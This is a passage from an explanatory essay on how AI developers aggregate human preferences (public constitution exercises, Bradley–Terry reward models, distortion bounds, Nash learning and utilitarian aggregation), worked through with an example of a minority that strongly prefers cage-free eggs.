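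Cederborg's own proposal would give each person real influence over any preferences the AI adopts about that person. If everyone else wanted Dave to no longer like cracking his knuckles, the AI would have to leave him alone. This would protect the 49%. It wouldn't give the advocates the egg default they want, since that default isn't about them, but it might help the hens a lot if they counted as individuals with a say.

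### Asking the public what an AI should do

Developers have asked the public for rules, and how they count opinions matters a good deal for small groups. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) came from an exercise that invited about 1,000 American adults to help pick rules for a chatbot. Participants could agree with a statement, disagree with it or pass. According to *Collective Constitutional AI*, they could add their own statements after voting on 30, and they contributed 1,127. Moderators cut these to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and ones that training couldn't put into effect.

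The researchers wanted to avoid a tyranny of the majority, so they didn't simply count votes. Software sorted the participants into two groups with similar opinions, A and B, and the researchers scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement:

score = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

If 95% of group A agreed with a statement but only 20% of group B did, it would score 0.19. The researchers then took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in the constitution Anthropic had written for its models. The lowest score among the selected statements was 0.723.

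A statement with equal support in both groups needed slightly more than 85% agreement to be included, and passing counted against it as much as disagreeing. A proposal with the 63% support that California's cage-free law won would have scored about 0.40. The ten advocates' proposal, with 10% support in each group, would have scored 0.01. The method lets a large minority block statements it dislikes, but gives a small minority no way to get a statement included, however much it cares. The researchers mention that they could instead have kept every statement and used each one in training according to its score. Unpopular statements would then have had a little influence.

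The example starting statements quoted in *Collective Constitutional AI* cover topics such as marginalised communities, free speech, and racist or sexist remarks. Anyone who wanted a rule about animals could propose one, but nearly everyone else would have had to agree to it.

In its 2025 collective alignment exercise, OpenAI asked people in 19 countries to rank four possible answers to each of a series of prompts and explain their choices. The rankings are ordinal, so they show the order of a person's preferences but not their strength. OpenAI focused on preferences that participants shared, left their disagreements for future research, and decided internally which changes to adopt.

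One prompt asked whether people should stop eating beef, and 14 participants ranked four answers. One answer set out environmental, health, ethical and cultural considerations and left the decision to the reader. Another stressed personal freedom, a third defended beef as part of many cultures, and the last argued that people should stop because cows are sentient and intelligent. Nobody ranked the answer telling people to stop first, 12 of the 14 put it last or joint last, and nine called it unacceptable. Most of them objected to a chatbot telling people what to do, so it would be a mistake to count their rankings as votes against cattle. The answer most often ranked first mentioned animal welfare as one consideration among several.

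*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) uses a part of the same exercise that did record intensity. Participants rated criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10, and the size of the number showed how much they cared. Suppose the hundred people in the canteen rated the criterion "recommend cage-free eggs". If the ten advocates gave it 10, half of the others gave it −1 and the rest gave it 0, its average would be 0.55, so it would count in favour of cage-free eggs even though only 10% of people supported it.

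A criterion's weight depends on the version of the data. In the full version, Hitzig and colleagues multiply a criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that one participant wrote and rated 10 therefore carries as much weight as one that 16 people gave an average of 5, which strongly favors a single person who cares a lot. In the core version, they keep at most four compatible criteria with the highest averages for each prompt, and they acknowledge that this version often reflects the dominant views among participants. A criterion averaging 0.55 would probably be left out.

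Public exercises like these have so far only supplemented rules that developers write themselves, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. Anthropic wrote the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, which relies more on explaining reasons than on listing rules. It includes the interests of non-human beings among many values Claude should weigh, without giving them a fixed weight, so Claude can consider the hens directly whether or not any advocates take part. A rule allowing this would have needed more than 85% support to pass Anthropic's public exercise. But nobody in the canteen voted for the constitution's provision, and another company could leave it out.

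## Pairwise comparisons and Bradley–Terry reward models

When a rater chooses between two draft canteen orders, the developer learns which one the rater picked, but usually not who the rater was or how much they cared.

People don't always click on the option they prefer. If they did, counting clicks between two options would be the same as majority rule. Someone who barely minds which eggs the canteen buys might pick caged eggs today and cage-free eggs tomorrow, while an advocate will pick cage-free almost every time. How consistently people choose is therefore indirect evidence of how much they care. The Bradley–Terry model makes some use of this evidence, but not enough to help the advocates much.

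### From clicks to scores

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their formula in 1952. Halpern and colleagues trace its central equation back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who used it in 1929 to rank players in tournaments. Every answer has a score, r, and the chance that a rater picks answer a over answer b is

P(a over b) = σ(r_a − r_b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

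The function σ (sigma) turns any number into a probability. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, a lead of 2 gives it 88%, and a lead of 5 gives it more than 99%.

Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed clicks as likely as possible. With two options, only the gap between the scores matters. Let g be the score of cage-free eggs minus the score of caged eggs, and let p be the share of all clicks that went to cage-free. The average log-likelihood of a click is then

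p · ln σ(g) + (1 − p) · ln(1 − σ(g))

Its slope with respect to g is p − σ(g), so it peaks where σ(g) = p. Solving for g gives

g = ln(p / (1 − p))

The fitted gap is therefore the log-odds of the pooled share of clicks, so the raters affect it only through that share.

### The egg case with consistent and noisy raters

Suppose first that everyone answers consistently. The ten advocates always pick cage-free eggs and the other ninety always pick caged, so p is 0.10 and the gap is ln(0.10 / 0.90) = −2.20. The advocates' 10 units don't affect this calculation, just as they didn't affect the vote.

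Now suppose that choices are noisy in proportion to intensity, so that a person who gains v units from cage-free eggs picks them with probability σ(v). An advocate picks them with probability σ(10), which is 0.99995. Each of the ninety picks them with probability σ(−0.5), which is 0.378. The pooled share is

0.10 × 1.00 + 0.90 × 0.378 = 0.44

and the gap is −0.24. Cage-free eggs still lose, but much more narrowly.

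It would be easy to conclude that the advocates' intensity has closed most of the gap. In fact, the advocates contribute 0.10 to the share in both calculations. All of the change comes from the ninety, who care so little that they often pick the other eggs. Noisy clicks can show that the majority's preference is mild, but they barely register how strong the minority's is. This is easiest to see by changing the advocates' stake while the others still lose 0.5 each:

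| Gain to each advocate | Share of clicks for cage-free | Fitted gap | Total gains minus total losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.413 | −0.35 | −35 |
| 2 | 0.428 | −0.29 | −25 |
| 5 | 0.439 | −0.24 | +5 |
| 10 | 0.440 | −0.24 | +55 |
| 100 | 0.440 | −0.24 | +955 |

Raising an advocate's stake from 10 to 100 changes almost nothing, because at 10 the advocate already picks cage-free eggs 99.995% of the time.

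Cage-free eggs win under noisy choice only if each of the ninety loses less than 0.223 units. Under the utilitarian sum, they win as long as that loss is below 1.11, because ninety losses of 1.11 add up to about the advocates' 100. If the others lose 0.5 each, cage-free eggs need 51 supporters out of 100 to win a vote, 20 to win the noisy comparison and five to win the sum.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a similar case in which the minority's claim is harder to dismiss. A company uses its customers' feedback to train a chatbot that helps school students apply to college. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This saves the majority a small inconvenience but leaves poorer students without information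 they need to afford college.

### How later steps shrink the minority's share

Two common steps in training can make the 44% share negligible. One is to collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent developers do this. If three randomly chosen people judged each pair of canteen orders, the majority would pick cage-free eggs 41% of the time, and the gap would widen from −0.24 to −0.36. With a much larger panel, the share would fall towards zero, as it would under majority rule.

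The other step is the final training of the AI against the reward model. In the ideal case that Halpern and colleagues analyse, training multiplies the odds of producing an answer by e^(k × score), where k is larger when developers let the model move further from its starting point. Suppose the system initially orders each kind of egg half the time. After training with k = 1, it orders cage-free eggs 44% of the time, which matches the pooled share. With k = 10 it orders them 8% of the time, and with k = 20 less than 1%. So even when the gap in scores is small, training with a large k produces a system that nearly always sides with the majority.

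### What happens with more than two options

With three or more answers, a Bradley–Terry model trained on mixed preferences ranks them in exactly the order of their Borda counts, as Siththaranjan and colleagues proved. The Borda count is an old voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of beating another answer drawn at random.

This happens because, at the best fit, the average win rate that the model predicts for each answer equals the actual one. The predicted win rate rises with the answer's score, so whichever answer wins more often on average must have the higher score. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that trains the AI on the clicks without a separate reward model.

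This has a surprising consequence for the canteen. Suppose it is choosing among several breakfasts. Ninety people rank caged eggs first and cage-free eggs second. The ten advocates rank cage-free eggs first and caged eggs last. Everyone answers consistently, and the developer asks everyone about every pair. If there are n breakfasts, then:

Wins for cage-free eggs = 90(n − 2) + 10(n − 1) = 100n − 190

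Wins for caged eggs = 90(n − 1) = 90n − 90

With two breakfasts to compare, caged eggs beat cage-free eggs by 90 to 10. With ten, they tie at 810. With eleven, cage-free eggs win by 910 to 900, and they also win with any larger number. The same nine in ten people prefer caged eggs to cage-free in every case.

Intensity affects the result here through the choice of alternatives. An advocate who would rather eat any of nine other breakfasts than caged eggs probably feels strongly about them, whereas the ninety rank cage-free eggs just below their favourite. But the distance between two places in a ranking is a poor measure of strength, because it depends on what else is on the list. If the nine extra breakfasts were slightly different porridges and a developer merged them into one, three options would remain and caged eggs would win by 180 to 110. Advocates could also exploit the rule by ranking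 caged eggs lower than their true preference.

Similar answers are a problem for language models, which can easily word the same reply in many ways. Halpern and colleagues report that Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) proved that near-duplicates can change the scores of unrelated answers in a Bradley–Terry model. Their remedy gives less weight to answers that have many others like them. Someone then has to decide which answers count as similar. This matters a lot for eggs, since a canteen manager might see caged and cage-free as the same breakfast.

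Shirali and colleagues show that the mix of comparisons matters even without duplicates. In one example, two equally large groups disagree about which of two answers is better, and a third answer is nobody's favourite. Raising the third answer's share of the sampled answers from 2% to 4% reverses the model's ranking of the other two. They also tested 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center opinion surveys, estimating how much each political group liked each option. A different mix of comparisons would change the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the winner for 136. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the clicks are accurate and the rule itself depends on the mix.

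The Borda count also tends to favour options that most people find acceptable over options that people love or hate. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, a third of users strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium ones. Medium summaries win, although they satisfy users less on average than either of the others. The rule may therefore help animal advocates win a modest reform but not a radical one. Cage-free eggs won the eleven-way contest only because they were the majority's second choice. If the advocates' favourite had been a vegan menu that the other ninety ranked last, it would have won at most 10% of its comparisons, however long the list was.

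### Two canteens with identical clicks

A better way to process the clicks would not solve the basic problem. Suppose a second canteen has no advocates, and each of its 100 people would lose 0.242 units from a switch to cage-free eggs. If they choose noisily, each picks cage-free with probability σ(−0.242), or 0.44, so the developer sees the same 44% share as in the original canteen. But switching would produce a net gain of 55 units in the original canteen and a net loss of 24 in this one. If each person answers once and anonymously, the two sets of clicks look the same, so no method can choose the better option in both.

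Siththaranjan and colleagues proved a general version of this in 2023 for people who answer consistently, and Shirali and colleagues extended it to any model in which the chance of a choice varies smoothly with the strength of the preference. One of their proofs works by diluting a population. In the egg case, this means multiplying everybody's stake by ten but giving those stakes to only a tenth as many people, while everyone else is indifferent. Out of 100 people, one advocate now gains 100, nine people lose 5 each and 90 don't care. The net gain is still 55, but the share for cage-free eggs moves from 44% to 46%. Each further dilution moves the share closer to 50% without changing the net gain, whichever option was better to begin with.

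Siththaranjan and colleagues show that comparisons do rank options by average utility when people's departures from the average follow the same random pattern for every option. That may be roughly true of tastes in writing style, but it isn't true in the canteen, where the advocates differ from everyone else about one option in particular.

### How much can go wrong: distortion

If no method can always find the best option, it is worth asking how bad the mistakes can get. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this with distortion, a concept from the study of voting rules:

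distortion = best achievable average utility / average utility that the method delivers

They take the worst case over all possible populations and assume that the developer has unlimited clicks. A distortion of 1 is perfect. Utilities must lie between 0 and 1, so the egg case needs a zero point. If each person's less preferred eggs count as zero, cage-free eggs have a total utility of 100 and caged eggs a total of 45. A method that picks caged eggs therefore falls short of the best total by a factor of 2.2 in this canteen.

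Their results depend on β (beta), which measures how closely people's clicks follow their preferences. The chance of picking one answer over another is σ(β × the difference in utility). People often click on the answer they like less when β is small, but almost never when it is large, even if their preference is slight. If the advocates' 10 units count as a utility of 1, the noise in the egg case corresponds to a β of 10.

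Careful raters give worse measurements of intensity than less careful ones. The table shows the egg case at different levels of β, along with the lowest worst-case distortion any method can achieve, (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

| β | Share of clicks for cage-free | Unavoidable worst-case distortion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.2% | 1.08 |
| 4 | 50.3% | 2.07 |
| 10 | 44.0% | 5.00 |
| 40 | 20.7% | 20.0 |
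| No noise | 10.0% | Unlimited |

Cage-free eggs win when raters are very careless. An advocate's preference is twenty times as strong as anyone else's, and at a β of 1 it moves the chance of a click about 18 times as far from 50%. At a β of 10, it moves that chance only four times as far. But with careless raters, a developer would need roughly 7,000 clicks on this one pair to be confident that 51.2% was not an even split. The developer also can't choose β, because it depends on how people make up their minds.

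The proof of the unavoidable distortion uses a population much like the one in the egg case. Suppose the canteen has 100 possible suppliers, one of them cage-free. Each of the ten advocates gains 10 from the cage-free supplier and nothing from the rest. Each of the other ninety people gains 0.223 from any caged supplier and nothing from the cage-free one. When the cage-free supplier is compared with a caged one, the advocates almost always click on it, while the others click on the caged one only slightly more often than not. These preferences balance exactly, so every pair of suppliers splits 50–50. The clicks therefore don't distinguish the cage-free supplier from the rest, and any method can only guess. The cage-free supplier is worth 100 units in total and a guess is worth about 21 on average, so the canteen falls short by a factor of nearly 5.

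Gölz and colleagues prove that standard RLHF does worse than this minimum. For large β, its distortion is at least about β, twice the minimum, and at most on the order of β². These bounds apply when developers don't limit how far training can move the model from its starting point. With the usual limit, the worst-case distortion grows exponentially with β.

Suppose, for example, that 10,000 people eat at a chain of canteens. A cooked breakfast would give 9,997 of them 10 units of benefit each, porridge would give them 1 unit, and tofu scramble nothing. The other three people would gain 10 units each from tofu scramble and nothing from the rest. The starting model almost never orders a cooked breakfast, and the limit on drift prevents it from learning to, so it effectively chooses between porridge and tofu. But nearly all of the training clicks compare something with a cooked breakfast. If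 each person compared both with a cooked breakfast once, porridge would win about 2.7 times in total, mostly by accident or indifference, and tofu about 3.5 times, mostly because of the three people who like it. The reward model therefore scores tofu above porridge, and the canteens serve it. This provides 30 units of benefit in total, whereas porridge would have provided 9,997.

This time the error favours the intense minority over people who each care mildly but together have far more at stake. Reward models can therefore be biased toward or against people who care a lot, depending on which comparisons the developer collected.

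The exponential result may be too pessimistic about actual training. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026) analyse RLHF with reward clipping, which caps extreme scores, and their subtitle calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner". Haghtalab co-authored both papers. The conference version focuses on the mismatch between the answers in the training data and the answers the model gave before RLHF. The breakfast example depends on that mismatch, so developers could avoid the worst of the problem by comparing answers that their model is likely to give. That wouldn't help the advocates in the original egg case, where there were only two options and the clicks still favoured caged eggs.

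### Alternatives to a single score

Gölz and colleagues found that an existing method, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the lowest possible distortion. Instead of scoring answers, it treats training as a game between two players. Each chooses an answer or a random mixture of answers, and the player whose answer people would more often prefer wins. The AI learns a mixture that no opponent can beat on average. Voting theorists call this method maximal lotteries.

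The guarantee holds because the AI's mixture wins at least half of its comparisons whatever the opponent chooses, including the option with the highest average utility. Noisy clicks can produce an even split despite a large difference in utility, but only up to the limit in the table, so the mixture can't fall short of that option by more than the limit.

Nash learning has the best worst-case guarantee, but it does not always give the advocates the best result. With two kinds of eggs, caged eggs win 56% of the clicks, so Nash learning would order caged eggs every time. It would also order them from the eleven-breakfast menu, where the Borda count chose cage-free, because caged eggs beat each of the other ten breakfasts by 90 to 10. Nash learning always picks a Condorcet winner when there is one, so, like the Condorcet criterion, it does not account for how strongly people hold their preferences.

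Nash learning does preserve disagreement that a single score can't represent. If people prefer porridge to eggs, eggs to toast, and toast to porridge, no set of scores can fit all three results, and Nash learning would give a mixture of the three. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (Koriyama and Liang, 2026) proposes another way to preserve such cycles. The method starts from one answer, moves at random to another with a bias towards answers that people prefer to the current one, and repeats. The AI learns to give each answer as often as this process visits it in the long run. When preferences contain no cycles and fit a single set of scores, the method gives the same result as RLHF. Two options can't form a cycle, so in the egg case it would begin and end with the 44% share.

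Developers can also keep a single score and change how they fit it. An, Nakshbandi and Du argue in *Differential Voting* (2026) that the loss function, the formula that penalises a model for wrong predictions, determines which voting rule a reward model follows, and they design losses that correspond to several classical rules. This makes the choice of rule explicit, which is better than adopting the Borda count by accident. But developers would still fit the model to pairwise clicks, so they could choose any of these rules without learning how much anyone cares.

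Siththaranjan and colleagues propose having the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. A wide range indicates that people disagree or that raters used different criteria. They tested this on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The models attributed much more of the variation to hidden differences when trained on both kinds of judgment together. A standard reward model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one 25% of the time. Scoring each answer by the bottom of its range reduced this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

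In the canteen, that cautious scoring would come close to giving a minority a veto. If the menu were long enough for the model to learn that a tenth of people put caged eggs at the bottom, it might avoid them. It might equally avoid a vegan menu that a different tenth hated. The model would be responding to how low people ranked an option and how many did so, which isn't the same as how much they cared. Siththaranjan and colleagues, who sympathise with the low-income students, also warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

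Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, avoid some of the conflict by giving different answers to different groups of users. Their algorithm achieves the lowest possible worst-case distortion for every group at once, even when the groups overlap. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite, the group's distortion approaches 1. They tested the algorithm on people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning. Giving groups different answers works well for coffee, but it wouldn't satisfy the advocates, because their preference is about what the other ninety people eat.

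### Recovering intensity with more information

To get better results, a developer needs more than one anonymous click per person, and the simplest addition is a second click from the same person. In the original canteen, 22.8% of people would pick cage-free eggs both times if asked twice, because the advocates almost always would. In the canteen where everybody has the same mild preference, only 19.3% would, so a developer who can link each person's answers can tell the two canteens apart. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some assumptions about how preferences relate to an answer's features, two comparisons per person are enough to work out the mix of views in a population.

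But repeated clicks mostly show who disagrees, and they are still a poor measure of how strongly people disagree. An advocate with a stake of 10 would pick caged eggs about once in 22,000 tries, and one with a stake of 100 would essentially never pick them, so nobody could click often enough to show the difference. Even for weaker preferences, the method depends on people making mistakes at a rate that reflects how much they care, and some advocates would never pick caged eggs, however small their stake.

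Shirali and colleagues found that a developer with one label from every type of person for each pair can train an AI directly towards the highest average utility. Their method uses only the pairs on which all the types agree, and they proved that with more than three types any such method has to discard the rest. Suppose a panel has one advocate who strongly prefers cage-free and nine others who mildly prefer caged. If they choose noisily, they agree unanimously about once in 6,400 tries. When they do, they are 245 times as likely to have agreed on cage-free as on caged, because nine people are more likely to all choose against a mild preference than one advocate is to choose against a strong one. Unanimous panels therefore reflect intensity almost perfectly, but using only them discards nearly all the data. In a test with three simulated types who liked long, short or medium-length text,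 training a reward model only on unanimous labels raised its agreement with the true average preference from 89.6% to 93.9%. Shirali and colleagues suggest that it may be more practical to train a separate reward model for each type and average the scores.

Response times are the most promising source of information about intensity, because they can be used without knowing who the raters are. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of quick decisions in psychology. In this model, a person gathers evidence for one option or the other, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a threshold. A stronger preference makes the evidence build faster, so the person decides sooner. If the timing is ignored, the model's choice probabilities follow the Bradley–Terry formula.

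Response times keep falling as stakes rise, even after the choices themselves have stopped changing. If the ninety took ten seconds on average to choose between the two orders, then under the model, advocates with a stake of 10 would take about two seconds, and advocates with a stake of 100 about a fifth of a second. Echenique and colleagues give each click a weight that depends on how long it took, and prove that the weighted average recovers the population's average preference from a single anonymous click per person. In tests on simulated data and on real choices between smaller, sooner rewards and larger, later ones, their estimates kept improving with more data, while estimates from clicks alone levelled off at the wrong answer.

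Using this method in the canteen calls for caution. Nobody can read two orders in a fifth of a second, so reading time could hide the differences that matter. The model can allow for reading time, but crowdworkers who click quickly because they are bored would look like passionate advocates, and so would anyone who clicked quickly after learning that fast clicks count for more. The method also assumes that everybody has the same threshold, which raises the old problem of comparing units between people. If advocates think more carefully than other people before answering, the method will understate how much they care.

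The immediate obstacle is that developers mostly don't collect this information. Echenique and colleagues note that standard datasets for training language models don't record response times, although recording them would be cheap. Datasets that keep each rater's separate judgments are also scarce, according to *Whose Gold?* (2026). HelpSteer2, which is widely used, provides only combined scores and doesn't identify who gave them. PRISM has a single participant for each conversation, so no two people judge the same answers. MultiPref is one of the exceptions, with 10,461 comparisons that four people each judged on a five-point scale of preference. Its raters could at least indicate whether an answer was much better or only slightly better, which they couldn't have done by just clicking the answer they preferred.

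## Adding up strengths of preference, and whether the minority should win

Suppose a developer weren't limited to pairwise clicks and knew exactly how much each of the hundred people in the canteen cared about eggs. The obvious next step would be to add up the numbers, and cage-free eggs would win by 100 units to 45.

More generally, let s be the advocates' share of the population, G what each advocate gains and L what each of the others loses. The minority wins when

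s × G > (1 − s) × L

When strengths of preference are added up, a tenth of the population wins if each member has more than nine times as much at stake as each person in the majority. One per cent would need more than 99 times as much. In the egg case the ratio is 20, so the advocates' total is 2.2 times the others'. An adjustment in favour of the other ninety people therefore changes the result only if it multiplies their total by more than 2.2.

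Unlike a majority vote, the sum needs a defence of addition and a common unit.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi published the best-known argument for adding in 1955. It has three assumptions, which Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out:

- Each person's preferences follow expected utility theory, which gives every outcome a number and values a gamble at the average of those numbers, weighted by their chances.
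- The overall ranking, of what is better or worse for everybody taken together, follows expected utility theory too.
- If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall. Economists call this a Pareto condition.

Given these, the overall value of any prospect must be a weighted sum of people's utilities,

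V = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

give or take a constant, where every weight w is positive.

If everyone is indifferent between two prospects, the Pareto condition implies that the prospects are equally good overall, so overall value can depend only on people's utilities. Each person's utility for a coin flip between two outcomes is halfway between their utilities for those outcomes, and the flip's overall value must also be halfway between the outcomes' overall values. Only a weighted sum of people's utilities meets this requirement for every possible flip.

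This rules out any direct concern for equality. Suppose two diners want the same dessert, and each values the whole at 10 units and half at 5. Each is indifferent between getting half and flipping a coin for the whole, so splitting and flipping are equally good overall. If it doesn't matter who gets the dessert, flipping is also as good as giving it all to one of them. So splitting is no better than giving one person everything. Anyone who finds that hard to accept has to reject an assumption. Greaves notes that people who value equality of well-being for its own sake have a principled reason to reject the Pareto condition for gambles, and that Peter Diamond and Amartya Sen questioned whether an overall ranking has to follow expected utility theory.

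Sen and the economist John Weymark also objected that numbers derived from gambles may not measure well-being. A diner who refuses a risky lunch might be cautious rather than especially fond of the safe one. Greaves replies that the early utilitarians never settled which quantity "well-being" meant, so Harsanyi was entitled to define it this way. That reply is reasonable, but Greaves accepts another objection that matters more for eggs, which is that the theorem leaves the weights between people open. Weights that count each of the ninety others three times as much as an advocate satisfy all three assumptions. The sum would then be 100 against 135, and caged eggs would win.

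One could assume that people are interchangeable, so that swapping two people's utilities never changes the ranking. This makes the weights equal, but it helps only if everybody's numbers are already in the same units. *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism* points out that Harsanyi didn't think any such assumption was necessary. He imagined an impartial observer with an equal chance of being anyone in society. In the canteen, the observer would have a 10% chance of gaining 10 units and a 90% chance of losing 0.5, an average gain of 0.55, and so would choose cage-free eggs. But the observer still has to know how an advocate's gain compares with another diner's loss.

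### Comparing one person's gain with another's loss

Harsanyi thought that people compare how much others would enjoy things all the time. *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Harsanyi, 2008) gives the example of someone with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert who wonders which friend would enjoy it most. In his account, a person's satisfaction depends on their circumstances and on psychological traits that come from their genes, education and experience. The laws that link these things to satisfaction are the same for everybody. Nobody knows those laws well, so people's estimates will often be wrong, especially across cultures, but the comparisons still have meaning.

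Harsanyi also thought that some preferences are hard to compare between people. Ordinary pleasures and misfortunes are fairly easy, but he could imagine a group of people who claim to love a very obscure kind of abstract art that he doesn't enjoy. He might have no way to tell whether they really enjoy it or are deceiving themselves. In the egg case, everybody knows roughly what it is like to pay slightly more for lunch, but an advocate's concern for hens is harder to judge. Like Harsanyi with the art, one of the ninety who has tried and failed to see why hens matter may doubt whether an advocate's 10 is real.

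Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, defends comparing utility between people. His unit is the smallest change in happiness that a person can notice, which the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed in the nineteenth century. If caged eggs lowered an advocate's mood by twenty noticeable steps and cage-free eggs lowered another diner's by one, their preferences would be weighted 20 to 1. The unit measures distress but not conviction, so an advocate who judges that cages are wrong but feels no worse for it would score close to zero.

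### How normalisation decides the case

A developer who can't measure people's preferences in a common unit can impose one by normalisation, rescaling each person's numbers to the same range. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) give each person's worst outcome a 0 and their best outcome a 1, then add up the scores. The result depends on which outcomes are included.

If the only decision is which eggs to buy, each advocate gives cage-free eggs a 1 and caged eggs a 0, and each of the others does the reverse. Caged eggs win by 90 to 10, the same result as under majority rule.

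The advocates do better when the scale covers many decisions. Suppose everybody also has 20 units at stake in other matters, such as opening hours, prices and music, and that each person's stakes add up. An advocate then has a total range of 30, and eggs make up a third of it. Each of the others has a range of 20.5, and eggs make up about a fortieth of it.

| Units each person has riding on other matters | Score for cage-free | Score for caged | Winner |
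|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 90.0 | Caged |
| 2 | 8.3 | 18.0 | Caged |
| 7.3 | 5.8 | 5.8 | Roughly a tie |
| 20 | 3.3 | 2.2 | Cage-free |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.45 | Cage-free |

The table assumes that advocates care as much as anyone else about everything apart from eggs. Relative utilitarianism gives a person's preference about eggs less weight the more that person cares about other things, so advocates lose some of their advantage if they care more than others do about those things. When the others have 100 units at stake in other matters and each advocate has more than about 213, caged eggs win, even though the advocates feel as strongly about hens as before.

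Whoever draws up the list also has a lot of power. Suppose somebody adds a proposal to serve foie gras every day, which each advocate would count as a loss of 300 units and the others wouldn't care about. With 100 units at stake in the remaining matters, the advocates' score for cage-free eggs falls from 0.91 to 0.24, and caged eggs win with 0.45. This happens even if nobody intends to serve foie gras. Rescaling by the spread of each person's numbers, instead of by the gap between best and worst, doesn't fix this weakness.

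Dhillon and Mertens accept that a group's ranking of two options can depend on what other options there are. The economist Kenneth Arrow had required that it depend only on how the group's members rank those two. Dhillon and Mertens argue that this rules out taking account of intensity, because we can tell that someone strongly prefers one option to another only by comparing both with something else. They drop the part of Arrow's requirement that excludes such comparisons, and relative utilitarianism is then the only rule that satisfies their conditions.

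Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, reach the same rule by adding a fairness condition to Harsanyi's assumptions. They measure an option's value to a person as the chance of the best outcome in a gamble between that person's best and worst outcomes that the person considers just as good as the option. If an advocate puts life with caged eggs at 60% and life with cage-free eggs at 65%, the advocate's preference for cage-free eggs has a strength of 0.05. Under the fairness condition, two options are equally good if two people have opposite preferences of equal strength and everyone else is indifferent. Karni and Weymark acknowledge that this treats everyone as having the same capacity for well-being even if they don't. They follow the economist Lionel Robbins in defending this as an ethical principle rather than a scientific finding.

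In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) prefer rules that use only each person's ranking of the possible policies, because an AI system can't find a common unit for strength of preference by watching how people behave. One of these rules lets any group veto a share of the policies equal to its share of the population. The ten advocates could rule out roughly a tenth of all policies, the ones they agreed were worst, whether they hated those policies or only disliked them a little.

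Developers could also combine the numbers without adding them. Max–min picks the option under which the worst-off person does best, so it compares how well off people are rather than how much they gain. If everyone is at 100 with caged eggs and a switch would put the ninety at 99.5, max–min keeps the cages. If everyone is at 100 with cage-free eggs and caged eggs would put the advocates at 90, it chooses cage-free. Nash welfare multiplies people's utilities together, so doubling one person's numbers doesn't change the result, but moving the zero point of their scale can. Suppose each person gets W units from the rest of life, plus their 10 or 0.5 if the canteen buys the eggs they prefer. Cage-free eggs have the larger product when W is above about 2.6. If W is zero, either choice leaves somebody with nothing and makes the product zero, so the best plan under Nash welfare is to buy cage-free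 eggs a tenth of the time. That tenth depends only on how many advocates there are, and it would stay the same if each of them gained 10,000 instead of 10.

### The case for the advocates

The simplest argument for letting the minority win is that people get more of what they want. This is most persuasive when everybody is sometimes in an intense minority. Suppose the canteen makes ten decisions like the one about eggs, and a different ten people care strongly each time. If the sum decides, each person gains 10 units once and loses 0.5 nine times, for a net gain of 5.5. Under majority rule nothing changes, so everybody misses out on that gain. But if the same ten people care strongly every time, each of the others loses 5 units over the ten decisions and would need some reason other than self-interest to accept the rule.

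In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose that power over any decision should be proportional to people's stakes in it. On their account, equal votes are right for national elections because citizens' stakes are roughly equal there, and most other institutions already depart from equality. Towns decide local matters without asking the rest of the country, and shareholders vote in proportion to their shares. Individuals decide for themselves what to believe because nobody else has much of a stake in it. They argue that giving equal power to people with very unequal stakes is disrespectful to those who have a lot to lose, since it leaves them at the mercy of people who hardly care.

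They also prove a simple theorem. For any two options, if each voter gets a number of votes equal to the difference the choice makes to their interests, and everyone votes for the option that is better for them, the option with the larger total benefit wins. In the canteen, each advocate would cast 10 votes and each of the others half a vote, so the advocates would win by 100 to 45. Majority votes can produce cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. These weighted votes can't, because they rank the options by a single total. The theorem also allows for extra weight on the interests of people who are badly off. If the ninety were poorer than the advocates, and society gave their losses more than about 2.2 times the weight, caged eggs would win.

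Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that someone who knows the stakes well enough to assign the votes still needs to hold the vote, because the weights show only how much a decision matters to each person, not which side they are on. A developer might know that egg sourcing matters a lot to members of the local animal welfare society and still need to ask how they would vote on a particular supplier. Voters also have no reason to lie once the weights are fixed, but they do when each person reports how strongly they feel.

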